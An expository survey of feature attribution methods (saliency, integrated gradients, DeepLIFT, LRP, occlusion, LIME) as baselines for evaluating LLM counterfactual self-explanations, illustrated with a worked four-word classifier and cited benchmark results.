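# Feature Attribution Methods as Baselines for Counterfactual Explanation

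## What attributions, counterfactuals and self-explanations claim

A feature attribution method takes a trained machine-learning model and one of its outputs, and gives each part of the input a number for how much it influenced that output. The best-known methods are gradient saliency, integrated gradients, LIME and Shapley values, which are usually approximated with SHAP. Researchers built these methods for models that return only a label or a number. Large language models (LLMs) such as ChatGPT can also write, so an easier approach is to ask the model to explain its own output. An LLM will readily list the words in a film review that it says influenced its answer, or rewrite the review in a way that it says would have changed the answer. To evaluate these explanations, researchers need a baseline to compare them with, and they usually use attribution methods.

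A feature is a part of the input that an explanation assigns a value to, such as a word, a sentence, a pixel or a table column. The score is the number being explained, which for a language model is usually the log-probability or logit (the raw value behind the probability) of one answer. An attribution is a list of numbers, one for each feature's influence on the score. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, close to the original, on which the model gives a different answer. A self-explanation is what the model writes when prompted to explain its own output.

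### A classifier with four words

The differences are easiest to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. Take a review classifier whose input is four words, "superb", "delightful", "slow" and "film". The variables z1 to z4 stand for them in that order, with 1 for a word that stays in the review and 0 for a word that someone has deleted. The score is

F = 2(z1 + z2 − z1·z2) − z3 − 0.5

and the classifier answers "positive" if F is above 0 and "negative" otherwise. The bracket equals 1 when at least one of the two words of praise is there, so a second word of praise adds nothing to the first. "Slow" costs a point, and "film" has no effect.

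| Words deleted | F | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | positive |
| "superb" | 0.5 | positive |
| "delightful" | 0.5 | positive |
| "slow" | 1.5 | positive |
| "film" | 0.5 | positive |
| "superb" and "delightful" | −1.5 | negative |

Deleting any one word leaves the answer unchanged, but deleting both words of praise changes it. Every larger deletion that changes the answer also includes those two words, so the true counterfactual is the review "slow film".

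An attribution for this prediction would be four numbers. A self-explanation, if the classifier could write one, might be the sentence "I called it positive because of the word 'superb'". It is hard to say whether that sentence is true, but *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanation* (2020) offers two measures that help. A feature is necessary to the extent that changing it alone changes the answer, and sufficient to the extent that holding it fixed preserves the answer while everything else varies. "Superb" is fully sufficient here, since F never falls below 0.5 while the word remains, but it is not at all necessary. The self-explanation is therefore true if "because of" refers to sufficiency and false if it refers to necessity. Much of the disagreement between explanation methods comes from this same distinction.

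### The closest input with a different answer

The standard formulation of counterfactual explanation comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their opening example is an applicant who did not get a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. In general, such an explanation names some variables and other values for them, and asserts that with those values, and everything else constant, the model would have given a different output. Ideally the change is as small as possible. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, write this as a constrained minimisation:

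x' = argmin d(x, x') subject to f(x') ≠ f(x)

Here x is the original input, f(x) is the model's answer, and d measures the distance between two inputs. The counterfactual x' is the input nearest to x that receives a different answer. For the four-word classifier, d can count deletions, and the minimum distance is 2.

Wachter and colleagues use a penalty in place of the constraint. They pick a target output y' and minimise λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x'), where f now gives a numerical output, and they raise the weight λ until f(x') is close enough to y'. Any standard optimiser will do. The choice of d matters far more, as their experiment shows. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades (GPA), an entrance exam score (LSAT) and race, coded 0 for white and 1 for black, and then searched for the change that would bring each prediction to the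 average. With plain squared distance, the search returned race values of 0.3 and −0.3. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it gave one student a GPA of 8.4, because GPA has a much narrower numerical range than the LSAT, so even relatively large changes to it add little to the distance. They then summed the absolute changes, each divided by the typical spread of that feature, and the results became short and readable. One student would have had an average prediction with an LSAT of 34 instead of 39. For the black students in the sample, race changed as well, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on it.

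There is no obvious distance function d for text. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, suggest that it may have to combine similarity of wording with similarity of meaning. Closeness alone is also not enough. In image recognition, the same minimisation produces "adversarial perturbations", barely visible changes that flip the label, apparently because the new image lies just outside the set of realistic images. Wachter and colleagues conclude that whether x' is a possible input matters at least as much as how close it is to the original.

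Martens and Provost had already explained document classifications by finding words whose removal changed the label, the kind of change the four-word classifier allows. Wachter and colleagues credit that work but regard it as tied to documents. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) reject that reading in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* and generalise the definition. For them, a counterfactual explanation is a set of features that is causal, meaning that resetting them all to default values changes the decision, and irreducible, meaning that resetting only some of them does not. A decision can have several such sets of different sizes, and someone who wants advice may prefer a larger set of features they can change to a smaller one that includes their sex.

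### Why some prefer counterfactuals to LIME and SHAP

Fernández-Loría and colleagues also make the fullest case against explaining decisions with attributions. If an attribution shows that income and loan amount weighed most in a refusal of credit, the applicant still cannot tell whether changing one would be enough, whether both must change, or whether even changing both would fail.

In one example, a system has three features, A1, A2 and A3, all equal to 1. It computes A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3 and decides "yes" if the total is at least 1. The Shapley values for the total are 6, 6 and 10, so A3 ranks as the most important feature. But removing A3 can never change the decision, because either of the other features is enough to reach the threshold. Computing Shapley values for the decision instead of the total gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly gives A3 no importance. However, these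 values are the same for a different system in which removing either A1 or A2 alone changes the decision, whereas in the first system both must be removed. A refused applicant therefore can't learn from the values which changes would reverse the decision, however accurately they are computed.

That argument is sound as far as it goes, and it is carefully limited to the point that nobody designed importance weights to explain decisions. Wachter and colleagues also criticise methods like LIME, which fit a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. They object that the result depends on the size of the neighbourhood, and that the estimated importance of a variable can vary widely even when there is only one variable.

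*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) collects further reasons from the literature, which seem to me of uneven strength. One is that counterfactuals are closer to human reasoning. This is based on *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of social-science research. It finds that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that such questions are often easier to answer than a request for all the causes. Strictly, this supports contrastive explanations, which account for the difference between two outcomes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) warns against conflating these with counterfactuals, though it grants that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible answers. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) also reports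 Ruben's dissenting philosophical view that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrast perfectly well.

The regulatory reason is that a counterfactual gives a person something to act on or contest without explaining the system's internal logic. Wachter and colleagues had in mind the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. But they hold that the GDPR contains no legally binding right to explanation, so they propose counterfactuals as good practice, not as a legal requirement. The last reason comes from the theory of knowledge. On one account, a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this idea to say that a fact explains a belief if the person would not hold the belief without that fact. A counterfactual states this kind of dependence, and anyone who can query the model can check it.

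Counterfactuals also leave things out. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, since it describes only some of the things the decision depends on. In the four-word example, "slow" lowers the score by a full point. An attribution can show this effect, but the counterfactual omits it because it doesn't change that word.

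### When the model gives the explanation

In a typical case, Randl and colleagues showed Llama 3-8B, a small open model from Meta, two sentences from a film review, the second being "Alas, these are only hints." The model labelled the review negative. When asked which phrase had influenced it most, it gave that second sentence. In a separate conversation, they asked it to edit the review as little as possible to flip its assessment, and it replaced the sentence with "And indeed, these are more than just hints." The first reply is a self-explanation that resembles an attribution. The second is a self-generated counterfactual, an edited input that the model offers as one that would change its answer. Checking this requires submitting the edited review to the model, and models quite often fail the check.

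The difficulty is that both replies look reasonable. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what determined the output. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes describes how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

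They therefore argue that human ratings of an explanation measure only its plausibility. A person who could judge faithfulness by reading would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Improved user performance is also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with it because highlighted punctuation warns them of an error, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decides. They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies and will fail on some input, so they suggest asking how faithful it is for a given model and task.

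The worry that an explanation is plausible but not faithful applies especially to self-explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that when a text generator learns from human-written explanations, plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. LLMs have learned to explain in much the same way, from human text and from conversations in which helpful replies are rewarded. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) therefore asked in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* whether ChatGPT's explanations support its predictions or merely give a sense of transparency.

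They compared those explanations with LIME and with occlusion, which deletes one word at a time. The choice was natural because feature attribution was by far the most studied type of explanation, and tests for it already existed. An LLM can also produce the same kind of output, a list of words with or without numbers, which makes the two easy to compare. Another reason is that they differ in origin. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that LIME, SHAP and saliency maps are explanations of a mechanism, and that the text an LLM writes about itself is not. LIME queries the model on altered inputs and calculates its numbers from the results, whereas an LLM can write a fluent explanation without any such test.

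Some later work relies more heavily on attributions. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) measures self-explanations by their agreement with attributions. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models on explanations built from an attribution method's top-ranked word, and calls these explanations "pseudo-faithful" because fully faithful ones are unavailable. The prefix is apt because, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, a list of important words is itself a claim about the model and needs testing, whatever procedure produced it. If a self-explanation disagrees with an attribution, either could be wrong.

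### What the comparison asks

A post-hoc method explains an output that a finished model has already given. The question is whether a self-explanation, the model's own account of its answer, identifies what determined that answer as well as a post-hoc method does. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) examines nearly the same question, for both attributions and counterfactuals, in LLMs that decide whether two database records describe the same thing.

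*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that one can learn what a model does on a particular altered input by running the model on that input. A four-word input has only 15 possible deletions, but a 200-word review has more than anyone could test, even before counting rewordings, so the reader needs a way to choose which changes to try. A self-explanation can suggest some, and may mention a cause the reader had not thought of. An attribution can also suggest some, by ranking the words.

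This also limits what a good result for self-explanation would mean. Kalyvas and colleagues treat self-generated counterfactuals as evidence about a model's behaviour, not as access to its internal reasoning. If an edit changes the answer, the edited words matter to the answer, whether the model or a person suggested the edit.

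## Gradient saliency and integrated gradients

One way to rank the words of a review with little computation is to differentiate the model. A neural network turns numbers into a score through smooth or nearly smooth steps, so the score has a derivative with respect to almost every input number. The gradient is the list of those derivatives, each of which is the rate at which the score would change if that input changed slightly.

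### From a score to one number per word

The first step is to choose the score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses an image classifier's raw class score, the logit, rather than the probability, because a model can raise the probability of one class merely by lowering the scores of the others. When only two answers matter, the difference between their logits is a natural choice. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains a model's choice between a singular and a plural verb by subtracting the logit of the rejected form from the logit of the predicted one. Longer answers pose a separate problem because they contain many tokens that could supply the score.

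Next, in the forward pass, the model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through the layers to produce the score, and the software keeps the intermediate values. The backward pass then starts at the score and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the embeddings. It stops there because a token is an entry in a list and can't be changed by a small amount. The backward pass uses the model's weights, so someone who can only send queries to the model cannot run it.

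This gives one derivative for each coordinate of each embedding, and the last step reduces these to one number per token. Suppose a token has the two-number embedding (2, −1) and the derivatives there are 0.3 and 0.9. One option is a norm, which measures the size of the derivatives and ignores the embedding. The L1 norm, for example, adds their absolute values to get 1.2. The other option is the dot product with the embedding, which multiplies each derivative by the matching coordinate and adds the results to get 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3.

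A norm measures how sensitive the score is to the token, but because it is never negative, it can't distinguish a word that supports the answer from one that counts against it. The dot product has a sign because it estimates how much the score changes as the token moves from a vector of zeros to its actual embedding. However, large derivatives of opposite sign can add up to almost nothing. Arras and colleagues use either the sum of absolute values or the sum of squares as their norm, because either can be added across a word's tokens to give a value for the word.

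### Saliency and input times gradient

The method of Simonyan and colleagues, now usually called saliency, starts from a linear model. If a class score is S(I) = w·I + b for an image I, the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to one particular image I₀ it is approximately so, with

w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀

A colour pixel has three such derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value, so their maps have no sign. They also interpret a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs to change least to affect the score most, which is close to the idea of a counterfactual. Combined with a standard method for segmenting images by colour, the maps located objects with a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 competition. The winner's error rate was 29.9%, but nobody had trained the saliency network on object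 positions.

Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the input value, which for text gives the dot product above. It is also motivated by linear models, where a feature contributes its weight times its value to the total, not just its weight. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) also points out a drawback. If black has the value 0, the product is 0 for every black pixel, so the map never highlights a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises it. The multiplication also makes maps look sharper, partly because the original image shows through.

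The zero in that example is an implicit reference input. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* that input times gradient is a first-order estimate of the change in the score when the input goes from all zeros to its actual value. Applying it to text therefore implicitly compares each token with a zero embedding.

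### Noise and saturation

Saliency maps of images tend to look speckled, with isolated pixels that seem to have nothing to do with the object. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The network may really rely on scattered pixels, in which case the map is correct. Or the derivative may fluctuate so sharply over tiny distances that its value at a single point means little. In support of the second, they moved an image along a path so short that its two ends look identical to a person, and found that the derivatives for one pixel changed substantially. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of n noisy copies of the input:

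M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + ε), with ε drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ

For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, Smilkov et al. recommend noise of about 10–20% of the range of input values, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad maps looked more coherent to them than plain gradients or integrated gradients. But they had no ground truth to compare against, and a map that follows the outline of the object better could still misdescribe the network. They also concede that the sharpening might have other causes.

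Averaging doesn't solve the second problem, saturation, which the four-word classifier has by design. Its score is F = 2(z1 + z2 − z1·z2) − z3 − 0.5. The derivative with respect to z1 ("superb") is 2(1 − z2), which is 0 when "delightful" is present, and the same holds the other way round. The full gradient for "superb", "delightful", "slow" and "film" is therefore

0, 0, −1, 0

Either word of praise alone has the same effect as both together, so when both are present, a slight change to either has no effect. Input times gradient gives the same four numbers as the gradient, since every input is 1. Saliency gives 0, 0, 1, 0, which is worse, because the only word it marks as important in a positive review is "slow", and it drops the minus sign that would have shown that "slow" lowers the score. SmoothGrad still gives 0 on average for the two words of praise, because noise makes 2(1 − z2) positive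 as often as negative.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if its values predict the effects of a specified set of changes to within some tolerance. It argues that gradients fail this test because they measure sensitivity to very small changes, while people make larger ones. The classifier's gradient, for example, predicts that deleting both words of praise has no effect, but deleting them lowers F by 2 and reverses the answer.

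### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients fixes this by measuring the gradient at many points between the input and a reference input, which stands for "no information". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the input, x′ is the reference input, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. In words, it is the average derivative along the straight line between the two, multiplied by how far the feature moved.

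"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the one-variable example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU is a common network component that replaces negative numbers with 0. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, as if x had no influence. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2, where it is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is exactly how much the function changed.

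For the four-word classifier, take the review with every word deleted as the reference input. At a point α on the path all four variables equal α, so the derivatives are 2(1 − α), 2(1 − α), −1 and 0. Averaged over the path, they give

1, 1, −1, 0

Both words of praise now receive credit. The values add up to 1, which is F(x) − F(0) = 0.5 − (−0.5). This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that it gives the size and sign of the values their meaning. With a language model, the user sums the values across each token's embedding coordinates to get one signed number per token. This keeps the total the same, which taking a norm would not.

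Completeness is easy to overrate because it restricts only the sum of the attributions. An attribution of 0, 0, 0, 1, which gives all the credit to "film", is also complete. Complete values also don't predict the effect of deleting a single word. "Superb" has a value of 1, but deleting it alone leaves F unchanged. Deleting both words of praise lowers F by 2, the sum of their values, so in this example integrated gradients correctly predicts the effect of deleting the pair but not of deleting either word alone.

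### How far the axioms go

Sundararajan and colleagues chose their method by axioms because they didn't trust experiments to distinguish a bad attribution from a model that behaves badly. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the reference input differ in one feature and receive different predictions, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients violate this, as the flat function above shows. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. They add that a feature the function doesn't depend on should get 0, and that attributions for a weighted sum of two models should be the same weighted sum of their attributions.

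Path methods add up gradients along some path from the reference input to the input. They are the only methods that satisfy completeness, implementation invariance and these last two axioms together. Among single paths, only the straight line, which integrated gradients uses, always treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that each such result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the case for integrated gradients still rests on assumptions.

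Sundararajan and colleagues themselves give an example in which Shapley values, another principled method, divide the credit differently. The function is min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller number all along the path. Shapley values, which average over many paths, give half to each. The researchers call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

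### Steps, reference inputs and vectors that match no word

A computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into m equal steps and take the gradient at the end of each step. With four steps on the review, α is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The derivatives for each word of praise are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, which average 0.75.

| Attribution | "superb" | "delightful" | "slow" | "film" | Total |
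|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, four steps, end points | 0.75 | 0.75 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, four steps, midpoints | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The total should be 1, so a total of 0.5 shows a numerical error. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step is exact here because the derivative is linear. Using end points instead gives a total of 1 − 2/m for m steps, so getting within 5% takes 40 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 steps for that accuracy, and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off. The check takes almost no extra computation, but errors of opposite sign in different tokens can cancel and go undetected.

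The reference input is harder to choose because no such check exists. If the reference for the review is "slow film" instead of the empty review, integrated gradients gives 1, 1, 0, 0, with a total of 2. "Slow" gets 0 because it appears in both the reference and the review. Neither attribution is wrong, since one measures the difference from the empty review and the other measures the difference from the same review without the praise. Shrikumar and colleagues frame the choice as a question, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?", and sometimes average the results over several references.

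Sundararajan and colleagues want a reference input that scores near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. A near-zero score isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score is zero, and attributions measured against it would partly reflect the alteration. For images they use a black picture. For text they use a zero embedding for each word, which they admit isn't a valid input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero is the extreme case of an unimportant word.

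The usual alternatives are the embeddings of special tokens. A padding token fills out short texts to a common length, but software normally hides padded positions from the model, so the token's embedding may have had little or no training. A mask token stands for a hidden word. It appeared constantly in the training of BERT, an older language model that learned by filling in hidden words, but most models that generate text were never trained with one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires that the changes behind an attribution belong to a family that the model's training covered. By that standard, the mask token is a good reference for BERT, but models like Llama have no obvious one. Arras and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their tests partly because, without a ground truth, a user has no criterion for choosing the reference or the number of steps.

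Even with a sensible reference, integrated gradients relies on the points between the reference and the input, which may not be real inputs. Halfway from a zero vector to the embedding of "superb" is a vector that belongs to no word, and the model has never had to process it. The model's behavior at such points can change the attributions. If we replace z1 with z1² in the bracket, it becomes z1² + z2 − z1²·z2. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the new classifier gives the same score as the old one to all 16 reviews that can be made by deleting words. But integrated gradients changes from 1, 1, −1, 0 to 0.67, 1.33, −1, 0. "Delightful" is now twice as important as "superb", only because of how the function behaves between real inputs.

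In many current language models, the layers begin with a normalisation that divides a vector by its size. Halving an embedding therefore barely changes what the first layer computes from it, and much of the change in the score may happen close to the zero vector. Equally spaced steps take few samples there, which is another reason to check that the attributions add up to the total change in the score.

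### DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, runs the model on the input and the reference input, without following a path between them, and records how much each internal unit differs between the two. It then works backwards through the model, dividing the difference in the score among the units below. At each unit, it multiplies by the change in output divided by the change in input, where backpropagation would multiply by the slope. The contributions add up to the difference in the score, as completeness requires.

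Their saturation example is almost the same as the four-word classifier. The network computes 1 − ReLU(1 − z1 − z2), which equals 1 when at least one of two inputs is present. Relative to the empty reference, having both present lowers the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The multiplier is the ratio of these changes, 0.5, although the slope is 0, so each input gets a contribution of 0.5. If the classifier uses this network for its bracketed term, doubling the contributions gives 1 for each word of praise, the same as integrated gradients, from a single backward pass.

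DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. For a unit that outputs 0 until its input x passes 10 and then outputs x − 10, input times gradient gives x a contribution of 0 just below the threshold and a little over 10 just above it, although the output has hardly changed. DeepLIFT's contribution starts at 0 and rises smoothly. But DeepLIFT breaks implementation invariance, because ratios of finite changes don't obey the chain rule as derivatives do. This matters less when explaining one fixed model than when comparing several.

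Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older related method, starts with the logit and divides it among the inputs to each unit, layer by layer. If a unit adds inputs of 3 and 1 and has a relevance of 2, it passes 1.5 to the first and 0.5 to the second. The aim is for every layer's relevance to add up to the same total, a property called conservation. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original rules amount to input times gradient, apart from scaling and adjustments for numerical stability.

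Those rules don't fit transformers, the architecture behind nearly all LLMs. Their attention layers compute weights from the tokens, turn the weights into proportions with a function called softmax, and multiply the proportions by other values that also come from the tokens. An earlier version of LRP for transformers, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants. AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, introduced, passes relevance through them as well. It uses three additional rules:

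- When two quantities are multiplied, each gets half of the relevance.
- In a softmax, input i gets xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ), where xᵢ is the input, sᵢ the output and R the relevance arriving from above. Softmax gives positive proportions even when all its inputs are 0, so this rule leaves part of the relevance with a constant term and the token values need not add up exactly to the logit.
- A normalisation passes relevance through unchanged. A linear approximation at the actual input would leave about 99% of it with a constant term.

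Arras and colleagues show that all this is equivalent to input times gradient with an altered backward pass. For instance, they replace a product ab with 0.5ab plus a frozen copy of 0.5ab, which has the same value but half the gradient. Their version ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software, and with it AttnLRP takes hardly more compute than a plain gradient.

### Results on language models

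Arras and colleagues tested these methods on 29,000 sentences in which a model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They counted only the sentences that the model got right, and took the verb's subject as the correct explanation. The table gives the share of sentences in which the subject was among the two tokens with the highest values.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
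|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Input times gradient | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Random values | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

On BERT, the gradient norm is as good as AttnLRP. On the two Llama models, which are closest to current practice, it is barely better than chance, and input times gradient is only somewhat better. Arras and colleagues can't explain why the model families differ so much. AttnLRP isn't always best, since ALTI-Logit beat it on GPT-2 small with a score of 0.867. A self-explanation that beats a gradient-norm baseline on a Llama model may therefore have beaten a baseline that is close to random.

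Achtibat and colleagues included integrated gradients in their tests. For Llama 2, they replaced tokens in order of importance, once starting with the most important and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence, where a larger area is better. For Mixtral and Flan-T5, which answered questions about a passage, they measured how often the token ranked most important lay inside the correct answer.

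| Method | Llama 2 7B, film reviews | Llama 2 7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, top token | Flan-T5-XL, top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Random values | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

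Integrated gradients clearly outperforms input times gradient on Llama 2 but does far worse than it on Flan-T5. An unsuitable reference input could cause this, but we can't confirm that from these numbers. The case for SmoothGrad rested on how its saliency maps for images looked, and on Wikipedia text it does worse than random values. The question-answering columns are weaker evidence than the others because they assume that the model relied only on the marked answer.

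Both sets of results come largely from the same institute in Berlin, and the two papers share authors, so evidence from elsewhere is useful. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which adopted AttnLRP as its main method, compared it with a plain gradient on 60 cases in which an LLM had failed a realistic benchmark task. Perturbing the tokens that AttnLRP ranked highest fixed every failure, with 1.7 tokens on average. CP-LRP also fixed them all, with 2.0 tokens. The gradient needed 3.7 tokens and fixed 58 of the 60 (96.7%). The methods rank in the same order as before, but the gradient was still useful on these cases, and the gap is much smaller than on the Llama verb task.

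Researchers still use and modify the older methods. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares its method with input times gradient and with gradient Shapley, which, like integrated gradients, averages over points between a reference and the input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) proposes Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention weights at each generation step.

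That last paper also identifies a flaw in existing tests where a token's value sets the probability of keeping it in the perturbed input. A method with larger average values keeps more of the text and can score better for that reason alone. *ICE* (2026) tested gradients on seven models in six languages and found that the results depend on how the evaluator alters the text, as well as on the model and language. For LFM2 on French, gradients scored 73.4% against 59.6% for attention weights, but for Qwen on German, attention was slightly ahead, at 82.7% against 80.4%. A ranking of gradient methods on one model in English is therefore weak evidence about which baseline to choose for another model or language.

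## Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values

Gradient methods track very small changes to the numbers inside a model. Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values change the input itself, for instance by leaving out a word, and compare the scores before and after, so they can work without access to the model's internals. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places them in a family of 26 methods that differ in three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to measure, and how to summarise the measurements. The paper connects the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that differ in one circumstance. An attribution of this kind summarises the model's scores on counterfactual inputs, whether or not any of those inputs changes the model's answer.

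In the four-word classifier, removing a word means setting its variable to 0, and the score is F = 2(z1 + z2 − z1·z2) − z3 − 0.5. The three methods can differ here only in how they summarise the scores for the same 16 inputs.

### Deleting one word at a time

Occlusion runs the model on the full input, removes one feature, runs the model again and takes the difference:

attribution of feature i = F(x) − F(x without i)

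Occlusion removes one feature at a time, restoring each before moving on to the next. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applies this to words and phrases, and also looks for words whose removal improves a decision in order to find errors.

For "superb", "delightful", "slow" and "film", occlusion gives

0, 0, −1, 0

These numbers are the same as the gradient's, but occlusion gets them by deleting each word rather than predicting the effect of deletion. Occlusion measures whether a word is necessary, and neither word of praise is, so neither gets any credit.

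An obvious remedy is to delete pairs of words as well, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the text. The four words form six pairs, while a 200-word review has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. With longer texts, people often delete whole phrases or sentences. This reduces the number of features but helps with redundancy only if the redundant words are in the same phrase or sentence.

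### Fitting a linear model to many deletions

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, deletes many words at once and uses regression to work out what each contributed. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. For a text, it works as follows:

1. List the distinct words, and write each perturbed input as a row of 1s and 0s for words kept and deleted.
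2. Draw N perturbed inputs. For each one, pick at random how many words to delete, then which ones.
3. Run the model on each and record its score, usually the probability of one class.
4. Give each perturbed input a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with at most K words to the weighted scores. Its coefficients are the attribution.

The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

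Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z'))² + Ω(g)

where z is a perturbed input, z' is its row of 1s and 0s, and f(z) is the model's score for it. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which is zero for up to K words and infinite for more. Searching every possible set of K words would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first select K words with the lasso, a regression method that sets most coefficients to zero, and then fit those words by ordinary least squares. The weight π is an exponential kernel,

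π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A small σ makes LIME ignore all but the nearest perturbed inputs.

The user therefore chooses N, K, D and σ, as well as what to treat as one feature. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe the defaults of the official software: 5,000 samples, cosine distance, and a slight penalty on large coefficients that makes little difference with so many samples. If a word occurs ten times, LIME deletes all ten at once. The weight depends only on the share of words deleted. With s of d words gone, it is

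exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

where ν is the width in their notation and the default is 0.25. (The code calls it 25, because it multiplies distances by 100.) A copy of the four-word review with one word deleted then has a weight of 0.87. With two, three and four deletions, the weight falls to 0.50, 0.14 and 0.0003.

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrate LIME on a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

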